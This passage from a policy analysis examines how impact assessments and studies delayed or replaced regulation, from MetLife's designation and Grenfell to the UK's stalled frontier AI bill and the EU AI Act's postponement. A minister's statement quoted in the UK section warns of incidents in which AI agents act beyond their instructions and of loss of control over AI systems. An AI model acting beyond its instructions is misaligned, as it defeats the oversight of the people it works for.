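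The council also had no way to know what designation would cost, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers. Collyer did not accept this as an excuse, because the council had called cost irrelevant when it made the decision and had not promised to consider it later. An AI law could raise the same problem if it singled out certain developers first and left their obligations to be set later by regulation.

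Treasury Secretary Jack Lew defended the council in American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*, saying that its job was to address very improbable events and that the failures of AIG and Lehman Brothers would have seemed highly unlikely before the crisis. A defence of the ruling in The Washington Times (2016) countered that the council had imposed the vulnerability test on itself. That argument is persuasive on the first ground. Regulators can decide to plan for a disaster without estimating its likelihood, but they should say so. Lew's worry applies more to the second ground, since a duty to weigh costs is hard to meet when the benefit is avoiding a crisis that may never come.

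Cornelius Hurley, a law professor, told American Banker that the council could simply designate MetLife again with a better explanation, but it never did. The government appealed the court's decision to cancel the designation. The Trump administration then agreed to drop the case in January 2018, which made the cancellation permanent.

### Repeated postponement: the rear-visibility rule

A US law signed in February 2008, named after a two-year-old boy whose father had accidentally backed over him, ordered the Department of Transportation to set a rear-visibility standard for cars within three years. In December 2010 the department proposed a standard that in practice required a camera in every new car. The law allowed the department to extend the deadline if it notified Congress, and it extended it repeatedly. The draft final rule went to OIRA in November 2011 and stayed there for nineteen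 months, until the department withdrew it in June 2013. The department then extended its deadline to January 2015.

In the final rule, the department put the annual cost at roughly $550–620 million and the benefits it could price at no more than about $400 million. It justified the rule partly by harms it couldn't price, including what a parent suffers after killing their own child. The law also required it to issue a rule, whatever the costs and benefits.

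A reviewer who sees costs well above benefits has good reason to ask for cheaper options, and waiting had some advantages. Cameras became cheaper, carmakers fitted more of them voluntarily, and the rule's estimated annual cost fell from about $2–2.7 billion in the 2010 proposal to the much lower final figure. But voluntary fitting also reduced the benefits the department could credit to the rule, just as the insurers' discount did in the laundry example. The department expected cameras across the whole fleet to save 58 to 69 lives a year but attributed only 13 to 15 of those to the rule.

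Electoral politics may explain part of the nineteen-month delay. A 2013 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that reviews had slowed before the 2012 election, and officials described the White House holding back costly or controversial rules. This rule's delay would fit that pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how much of the delay came from the election rather than the analysis.

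A lawsuit forced the department to act. In September 2013, safety groups and parents, including the boy's father, asked a federal court to order the department to issue the rule. It did so on 31 March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case. The requirement took effect in stages and covered all new cars from May 2018, more than ten years after the law. Because Congress had already made the decision, an unfavourable analysis could delay the rule for years but couldn't prevent it. The parents could also sue over a missed deadline, which nobody could do in the asbestos case after 1991.

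### Competing industry studies: REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to supply safety data on them. The European Commission set out the idea in 2001. In 2002 the consultancy Arthur D. Little produced a forecast for the BDI, the federation of German industry. In its worst scenario, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and 6.4% of its gross value added, a measure of economic output. French industry commissioned a study that also predicted heavy losses. In September 2003, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote jointly to the Commission's president to warn about REACH's effect on competitiveness.

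The Commission's formal proposal, published a month later, was much less demanding than the draft released for consultation that May. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration. It also no longer required a full chemical safety report for substances made or imported in quantities under ten tonnes a year. The Commission's estimate of the direct cost to the chemical industry over eleven years fell from about €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion. Parliament and the Council later also reduced the data required for many low-volume substances.

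The forecasts only partly explain these changes. Thousands of companies and other groups had responded to the consultation, and three of the EU's most powerful governments would probably have fought for their chemical industries without any study. The forecasts gave them a large number to quote before the Commission had published its own full assessment.

Later costs were far below the worst forecast, a German scenario that implied losses of well over €100 billion a year in that country alone. But the Commission's own estimate was too low. A 2012 evaluation for the Commission put the cost of the first round of registrations at about €2.1 billion, nearly as much as the Commission had predicted for the entire eleven years.

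This comparison is slightly unfair to the German study, which assessed earlier and stricter plans, and lobbying may have made the final law cheaper. However, even the Commission's estimate of €12.6 billion for the stricter draft, spread over eleven years and the whole EU, was a small fraction of the German figure. The German study reached its total by assuming that registration costs would make suppliers withdraw chemicals and that manufacturers further down the supply chain would then lose production. Small changes in that assumption could change the estimated job losses by hundreds of thousands.

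Some of the cuts can reasonably be defended. A full set of tests may cost more than a company earns from a chemical it sells in small quantities, and if the company stops making it, customers may switch to something no safer. More analysis also helped to calm the argument. Industry paid for further case studies, on terms agreed with the Commission, and KPMG's 2005 report found little sign of the mass withdrawals of chemicals that earlier forecasts had assumed. Parliament and the Council reached a compromise in December 2006, and REACH, which the industry studies had helped to narrow, came into force in June 2007.

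### A presumption against new rules: Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It spread quickly mainly because the cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report of September 2024, the public inquiry into the fire, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, described decades of failure by government and the construction industry.

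The government had several warnings before the Grenfell fire. A cladding fire in 1991 had shown the danger, and in 2001 panels of the type later used on Grenfell burned violently in a large-scale test done for the government. Officials did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner recommended that the housing department review its fire-safety guidance, which builders found hard to follow. The department had not finished that review when Grenfell burned.

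The Inquiry attributed part of the delay after Lakanal House to the government's campaign to cut regulation. It found that this campaign dominated the department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". From 2011 a department that wanted to impose a new cost on business had to remove an equal one, and from 2013 it had to remove twice as much. Eric Pickles, the minister in charge of the department from 2010 to 2015, told the Inquiry that building regulations were outside this policy, but the Inquiry found that his officials and the documents of the time contradicted him.

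These findings concern deregulation, not impact assessments as such. The Inquiry did not trace the failure to an assessment that had weighed stricter cladding rules and rejected them. Impact assessments did supply the cost figures for the "one in, two out" policy, but that policy counted only the net cost to business. If a cladding rule would cost builders £10 million a year and prevent £50 million of deaths and damage, a cost-benefit analysis would show a net benefit of £40 million. The policy would still require the department to first cut £20 million of business costs elsewhere. The Trump administration's ten-for-one rule creates a similar obstacle, except that it counts regulations as well as costs.

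There are also good reasons not to put too much weight on deregulation, which can't explain why governments failed to act between 1991 and 2010. The Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, and serious failings by the bodies that tested and certified the products. It also found that the department was badly run and left too much responsibility for the guidance with one official. The building regulations already required outside walls to resist the spread of fire, and Grenfell Tower's did not. Clearer guidance would have made that breach harder to miss, but dishonest suppliers might still have evaded the rules.

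The fire ended the delay, and in December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential blocks in England over 18 metres high. The Building Safety Act of 2022 then set up a new regulator for high-rise buildings.

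## Did Britain use studies in place of AI rules?

In 2025 the House of Lords voted five times to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they use, and the government gave Parliament two studies instead. This is Britain's clearest case of studies taking the place of an AI rule, but the dispute was about who gets paid for books, songs and photographs, and the rule would not have made any AI system safer. Ministers have also not yet introduced the frontier AI law they promised in 2024. They did not order a study in its place, and their reason for the delay is less clear.

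### Five votes for disclosure

Companies train AI models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government began consulting on four ways to deal with this. It preferred a new copyright exception that would let developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out. Many writers and musicians were furious. A government bill on the use of data was going through Parliament at the time, so their allies could propose amendments to it.

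Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent member, led the effort. Kidron wanted ministers to make regulations requiring AI developers to reveal which copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them. A photographer who doesn't know that a company has copied her pictures can't sue it or ask for a fee. The Lords backed versions of the idea by these margins:

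| Date in 2025 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the clause each time. Ministers argued that they should not legislate on one part of the copyright problem before working through the consultation.

Early in May, before the second of these votes, ministers had offered an economic impact assessment of the four options and a report on the wider issues, both within twelve months. The Lords kept voting for disclosure. The government then cut the deadline to nine months and added a progress statement after six, and on 11 June the Lords gave way. The offer became sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, none of which requires ministers to act on the findings.

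### What the studies contained

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The impact assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no monetary values for the costs and benefits of the four options and no preferred option. Officials said the evidence and the international situation were changing too fast, and they considered this level of detail proportionate.

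Most of the figures in the assessment describe the size of the creative industries and the AI sector. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion, though the two overlap because the official definition of the creative industries includes software. Officials described the effects of the options in words. Compulsory licensing might raise creators' income, but some foreign developers might delay releasing their models in Britain or leave. A broad exception would suit AI companies best and might discourage investment in creative work. Officials considered the overall effect of the opt-out version on creative industries uncertain.

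Some of this uncertainty was unavoidable. Companies train most frontier models abroad, and the government knew of none being trained in British data centres. A change in British copyright law might therefore have little effect on what developers copy, unless it also covered models trained elsewhere and sold in Britain.

Officials could still have attempted a break-even calculation. The assessment cites an OECD estimate that wider use of AI could add £55–140 billion to the British economy in 2030. If compulsory licensing kept enough models out of the country to lose 1% of that gain, it would have to be worth £0.55–1.4 billion a year to the creative industries to offset the loss. The comparison would have been rough, because there is little public information on licensing deals, but it would have shown how much the result depends on whether developers would stay away.

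A bigger problem is that none of the four options was a standalone disclosure duty, which the Lords had voted for. Disclosure appeared only in packages that also required licences or created an exception, so the assessment didn't estimate its cost separately. The Act allowed the government to assess alternatives as well, but officials decided that these needed more development first.

Any new law will also have to wait for a third assessment on the same subject, a full final-stage assessment required under the Better Regulation Framework. The government published the first, an options assessment, in December 2024, and the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed it. The second, the 2026 document, needed no further review.

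The second document, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did announce a change of policy. Ministers no longer preferred the opt-out exception. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had rejected it, although many of those repeated or built on template letters from campaigns. Some AI companies and researchers disliked the exception too, because they thought other countries offered easier terms. The government also agreed that more disclosure would help copyright owners assert their rights. It proposed to monitor other countries' rules on this and work with industry on best practice.

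There is a reasonable case for waiting, because Britain can learn from what happens elsewhere. American courts are still deciding whether developers may train on copyright works without permission, and the EU is reviewing disclosure rules that it only recently introduced. But the government applied the argument from missing evidence unevenly. Britain has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, and the same report proposed abolishing that protection because there was no evidence of its continuing value. Ministers treated a lack of evidence as a reason to remove the protection but also as a reason to delay a disclosure duty. One can defend the difference, since a disclosure duty would impose new costs and abolishing an unused protection probably wouldn't. Still, it shows that a government asking for more evidence is partly deciding who has to prove their case.

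### Applying the test

The copyright case meets every part of the test for substitution. The disclosure clause was a concrete rule, ministers offered the studies as an alternative, and the Lords eventually accepted them instead. The Act required the government only to publish the studies.

The studies probably did not defeat the rule, however. The government opposed it and had the votes in the Commons, and the Lords by convention give way to the elected house. Ministers had also offered the studies before four of the five defeats, and the Lords had turned them down each time. The shorter deadline may have made it easier for Kidron's supporters to stop, since they could point to something they had won. Without the studies, the Act would most likely still have passed with no disclosure duty.

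Copyright owners kept their existing rights. A developer who copies protected works in Britain for AI training still usually needs permission, a requirement that the exception ministers originally wanted would have weakened. Many creators were therefore better off with no new law, although their rights are hard to enforce. In one survey of artists, cited in the government's assessment, 22% had identified their work in AI training and 63% weren't sure.

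### The frontier AI bill

Britain's reluctance to regulate frontier AI began before the present government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it through several prime ministers. In a white paper of March 2023, the Conservatives left existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI. They thought it "premature" to act specifically on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

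For that white paper, ministers had commissioned an evidence paper from the consultancy Frontier Economics. It mainly counted commercial effects, such as what businesses would spend on compliance and what they might gain if regulation made customers trust AI more. Such figures are useful for comparing ways to regulate AI in shops or hospitals, but they are of little use in deciding whether to make a developer test if a model can help with a biological weapon, because the main benefit of that rule would be preventing a disaster.

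Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in autumn 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand. By February 2024 his government accepted that all countries would eventually want some binding requirements on the most capable systems. Labour went further in its July 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without committing to a particular bill.

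While in opposition, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". In November 2024 Kyle said the government would legislate the following year to make companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. Ministers promised to consult first, but the consultation was repeatedly delayed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill too. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, that would not be ready for at least another year.

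By autumn 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, but still no AI bill. The plan for compulsory testing had lapsed along with the bill. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, still depends on developers' consent. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

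In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, and it doesn't oblige a company to act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee found ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. It wants new legislation alongside other measures, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

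The first item on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The same gap would limit an impact assessment. Analysts can estimate how much a testing rule reduces a risk, but they can't say whether the rule does enough without some view of how much risk is tolerable or what reducing it is worth. Ministers would have to make that judgement whether or not they commissioned more research.

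The committee published its report only five weeks after its first hearing, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) dates to 13 October. Members had already questioned the AI minister in July, before the committee changed its name, as the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows. Designing a workable law takes longer than a committee inquiry, but a government would not have needed two years to collect the main arguments and evidence.

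The frontier AI bill does not meet the test for substitution. The government has published neither a draft nor an impact assessment, and a manifesto promise isn't concrete enough to count as a rule. No statute ordered a study in the bill's place. The institute's years of testing began under a government that had no such bill, which weakens the argument that Britain used the testing to avoid legislating.

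### Why the bill did not come

Ministers have said that they want evidence before rules. Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Like Sunak, he didn't say what result would be enough. This explanation has become less convincing with time. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions, and said that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. A minister who accepts both points can still doubt whether a particular rule would work, but can hardly say that there isn't yet a problem to regulate.

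A second explanation is that Britain did not want to annoy Washington after Donald Trump's return to office. The Guardian gave this as the reason for the delay in February 2025. Its Labour sources were unnamed, but the timing fits. Ritchie and his co-authors suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment, and that the institute may have changed its name from "safety" to "security" to keep in step with allies. They present both ideas as guesses. No published government document gives alignment with Washington as the reason, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because governments seldom write such things down.

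The third explanation is that the government held back a bill to protect the institute's access to models. The institute needs to see models before release, and developers offended by a law might stop allowing it. Narayan's statement supports part of this explanation. It said officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that the institute was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. Access was evidently valuable and not guaranteed. But Narayan did not connect it to the missing bill, and the same worry could also be a reason to legislate, since a statutory right to test models would make Britain less dependent on developers' goodwill. How much less depends on whether companies would rather comply than leave a fairly small market.

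### How often companies hold models back

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

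The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The two markets have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This suggests that unclear rules can keep products out as effectively as strict ones.

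These figures are a weak argument against a frontier AI law. Britain had no such law during the period, so its 7% can't measure the effect of one. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the capabilities index GovAI used. The EU waited once, for 71 days, and only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 companies held back no publicly released model from either market.

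Companies restricted some specialised models to selected users in those months, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of them widely available. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now limit European access to models more than European regulation does. If so, ministers have some reason to worry about Washington, but holding back a British AI law would not necessarily protect them.

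### Copyright and diplomacy

The studies ordered in the copyright dispute may also have delayed the frontier bill. If Kyle wanted one law for safety and copyright, as the Guardian reported, then the safety measures had to wait for a copyright policy, which had to wait for the studies due in March 2026. This link rests on press reports, and the official documents of March 2026 don't mention it. Nor can the studies explain the delay after March, when ministers could have separated the two subjects and gone ahead with safety alone.

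Burnham has given the most recent explanation for the lack of a British AI bill. On 30 November 2026 he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a British bill. There is a sensible argument for this order, because most frontier developers are in the US and China. But Burnham's preference is too recent to explain why no bill appeared in 2024 or 2025.

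Ministers' own statements support two of the five explanations, the wish for more evidence and the preference for international agreement. An official statement supports the premise of the concern about access, while alignment with Washington and the copyright dispute depend on press reports and inference. None of the five involves an impact assessment of the frontier bill that came out badly or took too long.

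### An AI clause in a week

Ministers moved much faster on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer systems of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government introduced it in the Commons in November 2025, and it had reached the Lords by June 2026. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI risks, including loss of control over AI systems. One week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation with industry to follow.

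Critics read the clause much more broadly. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and punish those that refuse. The power works through the supply chain, so if an energy company uses an AI model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and come under the Bill. A developer whose models no essential service uses would presumably stay outside it. That makes the power narrower than a general law on frontier AI, though perhaps not by much if essential services adopt the leading models.

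The clause does not appear to have had its own impact assessment. The assessments that accompanied the Bill predate the clause by eleven months, so they can't have included its costs. In the statement, Narayan promised discussions with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators but did not mention an assessment. Much of the cost will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Ministers went from considering this power over AI developers to tabling it in seven days, apparently without assessing it. This is the clearest sign that the duty to assess did not cause the frontier bill's delay.

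Smith objects to that speed. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is fair, and it wasn't the first about powers in this Bill. An earlier list of amendments from the UK Parliament includes one by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones to remove a much smaller power for ministers to change what official reports on the legislation must cover. He was responding to a Lords committee that checks how much authority bills give ministers.

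Smith has less support for her claim that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access to frontier models. She relies on GovAI's 7% figure, which covers eight years and mostly reflects data protection, and she does not mention that no such delays occurred in early 2026.

The Commons committee had planned to test the Bill's new protections against the evidence from its inquiry, but its report came out more than three weeks after the Lords debate. MPs did not have the clause when they examined the Bill in detail. Because the Bill began in the Commons, it must return there for MPs to consider the Lords' changes, usually in a short debate, before it can become law.

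## How did impact assessments affect the EU's AI rules?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets safety and documentation duties for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or controlling a medical device. The Commission assessed these rules in detail before proposing them. The Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models. These are the duties that apply to frontier AI, and lawmakers added them later without a comparable assessment.

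### The 2021 assessment

The Commission had largely chosen its approach before the assessment began. In a February 2020 white paper, it proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for everything else. Officials then compared five options: a voluntary labelling scheme, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. They preferred the fourth option, which was close to the white paper's proposal.

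The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020. It found that officials had mainly compared legal forms and said too little about what each option would require. They had not properly justified the four practices they wanted to ban, or explained how anyone could reliably identify a high-risk system when AI systems are complex and keep changing. The Board also asked whether the fixed costs would shut small companies out of the market.

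The Board approved a revised version of the report in March 2021, noting significant improvements, and the Commission proposed the law on 21 April. The rejection delayed the proposal by about three months. The Commission had planned to publish in the first quarter, so it missed its target by three weeks. Parliament and the Council then took three years to agree on the law. The Board improved the report, but its opinions don't show whether officials also changed the proposed rules in response.

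Even the second opinion criticized the cost figures, because officials had not given their sources. The draft put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000–7,000 per application at the start and €5,000–8,000 a year after that, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking compliance. It gave no figure for the benefits, because officials considered it impossible to calculate, for example, the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. The lack of a benefits figure made little difference in 2021, when the Commission wanted the law anyway, but it mattered a good deal when the Commission later wanted to postpone the law.

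### The €30 billion dispute

The cost estimate that made headlines was far higher, at €31 billion for European business by 2025, according to Tech Monitor. It came from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a report by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American pro-industry think tank ITIF. The report called the proposal the most restrictive AI regulation in the world.

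The Center had taken its main figure from a study done for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 a year for an AI system worth €170,000, or 17%. The Center seems to have multiplied all expected AI investment in Europe by 17%. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that the full 17% applied only to a company that was doing none of the required work already. Most developers check their systems for accuracy even when no law requires it.

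Correcting the first error alone reduces the €31 billion figure to about €3.1 billion over five years, or €620 million a year. That is close to the top of the Commission's range, which was €100–500 million a year for compliance plus about €100 million for verification. Correcting the second error would lower the figure further.

The Commission's figures had problems too. Its first-year costs for a system, excluding verification, come to €11,000–15,000, at most about half of what CEPS had calculated. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission's assessment omitted some of the study's cost categories. The Commission may have had good reasons, since companies would bear some of those costs anyway, but the Board had told officials to explain this kind of difference.

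The other dispute was about small companies. Makers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for keeping their products compliant. CEPS estimated that one would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. Voss (2022), a paper by the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, warned that such costs would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40%. The example assumes a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin, which gives a profit of €1 million, and costs of about €400,000. But the 40% figure is for the first year, at the top of CEPS's range, for a company with no such system in place. In later years the company would lose about 7% of its profits.

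Voss's company is also atypical, since some 94% of the EU's small and medium-sized businesses are microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees. A cost of that size could ruin one of them. The final Act allows microenterprises a simplified quality management system. The Board, industry and MEPs had all raised concerns about the burden on small companies, so the argument over costs probably softened the law a little for the smallest ones.

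### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Parliament and the Council added such duties during negotiations that ended in a political agreement in December 2023. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Makers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic risks" and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

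The 2021 assessment could not have covered the general-purpose duties, which were added later, during the negotiations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that duties added at that stage fell outside the original assessment, though its example is a duty to train staff in AI. The Council never assesses its own amendments, and the European Commission reported in April 2026 that Parliament, which used to assess some of its own, had stopped. Neither the Council nor Parliament appears to have published an impact assessment of the general-purpose duties.

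The EU adopted binding rules for frontier AI without an impact assessment, about a year after ChatGPT made such rules a pressing subject. The lack of an assessment may have helped the rules pass. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were pushing for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models, and they might have quoted an official cost estimate to support their case, as the industry forecasts were quoted in the dispute over REACH.

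The omission also had a drawback, since an assessment could have compared the 10²⁵ threshold with a higher and a lower one and shown which companies each would cover. The costs would have been fairly easy to estimate, because only a handful of companies train models that large. The benefits would have been much harder to estimate, and an assessment like the 2021 one would presumably have given no figure for them.

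### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output, a link that victims may find almost impossible to prove. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) had given the Commission's impact assessment a positive opinion with reservations.

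Parliament's legal affairs committee, where Voss was in charge of the file, ordered an additional impact assessment from Parliament's research service. The law professor Philipp Hacker wrote it, and it was published in September 2024. Hacker found that the Commission had considered too few options and had cut its cost-benefit analysis short, especially for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. He recommended a broader law that would also cover general-purpose AI and ordinary software, and would apply directly in every member state.

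Less than five months later, in February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive. It said it was doing so because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the Council, and that it would consider whether to propose something else. It did not mention Hacker's study. Several governments had doubted that the directive was necessary, partly because the EU had just updated its product liability law to include software. The announcement coincided with a speech in Paris in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation. Critics suspected the Commission had given in to American pressure, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied.

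The study can account for only a small part of the delay. Almost two years passed between the proposal and the study, and for most of that time lawmakers were waiting for the AI Act, whose definitions the directive relied on. Voss's committee was still consulting on the directive when the Commission gave up on it, and Voss, who had complained about the cost of the AI Act, opposed the withdrawal. No one offered the study as a substitute for the law. Hacker may have made a deal harder by recommending a wider law than governments would accept, but only the timing suggests this.

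### Postponing the high-risk rules

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026. The easiest way to comply is to follow harmonised standards. These are technical specifications from European standards bodies, and systems that meet them are presumed to comply. The standards were late, and many governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties and reduce some others.

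The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council followed on 29 June and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) delays the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, did not change.

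The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for its proposed amendments to the EU's AI rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the amendments as "technical in nature" and says there were no policy options that could be meaningfully compared. Parliament and the Council then adopted different options on several points. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, or by a final date at the latest, but lawmakers set fixed dates instead. The Commission also proposed giving existing AI generators six extra months to mark their output as artificial, and lawmakers allowed four. They also kept two duties that the Commission had wanted to remove.

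In place of an assessment, officials published the working document of 2025, which estimated savings of €297–433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Estimated saving a year | Result in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75m | Weaker duty kept |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | €68–204m | Postponed to fixed dates |
| Move supervision of some systems to the EU's AI Office | €3.7m | Adopted, with exceptions |
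| Reduce paperwork for companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized | €2.5m | Adopted |
| End registration of systems that qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules | €0.15m | Registration kept, with less information |

More than half of the total comes from the first line, which officials calculated by multiplying 222,750 companies that use AI by €1,000 each. They chose the €1,000 figure themselves after deciding that the survey answers leaned towards large companies. Lawmakers kept the duty in a weaker form, so much of this saving may never appear.

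The estimate for the postponement depends on the same survey, of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Officials calculated that a lack of standards would raise compliance costs by 34%. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Taking the middle of each range, and 80% for the top group, the average is:

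0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% ≈ 34%

Officials therefore seem to have counted everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without those respondents, the average would be about 57%, and the saving would be €113–340 million instead of €68–204 million. The survey had 44 replies, and the percentages for this question are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered it. The Commission may well have understated the saving, but it based its estimate on very little data.

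The European Commission accepted that postponing the rules could delay their benefits for fundamental rights, but it did not quantify this effect. It considered the delay proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely expensive.

Officials could have tested that judgement roughly with their own figures. They had estimated that the high-risk rules would cost €200–600 million a year, including verification, and presumably thought the benefits were greater. If missing standards raise that cost by 34%, to €268–804 million, starting on time is still worthwhile provided the benefits exceed the higher cost and the rules work without standards. But officials had decided in 2021 that they couldn't value the benefits. In 2025 they could therefore count the costs of the rules as savings, while the total left out the loss of protection.

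The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the Commission claimed to have done a cost-benefit analysis but had only added up savings. For example, ending the registration duty would have saved each company about €100, but authorities and the public would have lost a way to see which systems their own makers had exempted. It also notes that companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, likewise separates administrative simplification in the Commission's digital package from more substantive changes to safeguards.

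There was still a reasonable case for postponement. A rule protects few people if companies don't know how to comply and no authority can check, and small companies would have suffered most from the confusion. If the Commission had begun a full assessment in November 2025, the high-risk duties would probably have started before lawmakers could act on it. Waiting for the analysis would have helped keep the rules in place, because they were already law. But the Commission could have started sooner, since the standards bodies had missed their original deadline in April 2025.

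### Do cuts get less scrutiny than new rules?

Critics of the omnibus laws see a double standard, in which officials must spend months justifying a new safeguard but can remove or postpone one with hardly any analysis. They have some support, because the Commission proposed changing the EU's digital laws before it had finished studying how they work together. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the digital package as a first step, with a wider check on those laws' combined effect to follow.

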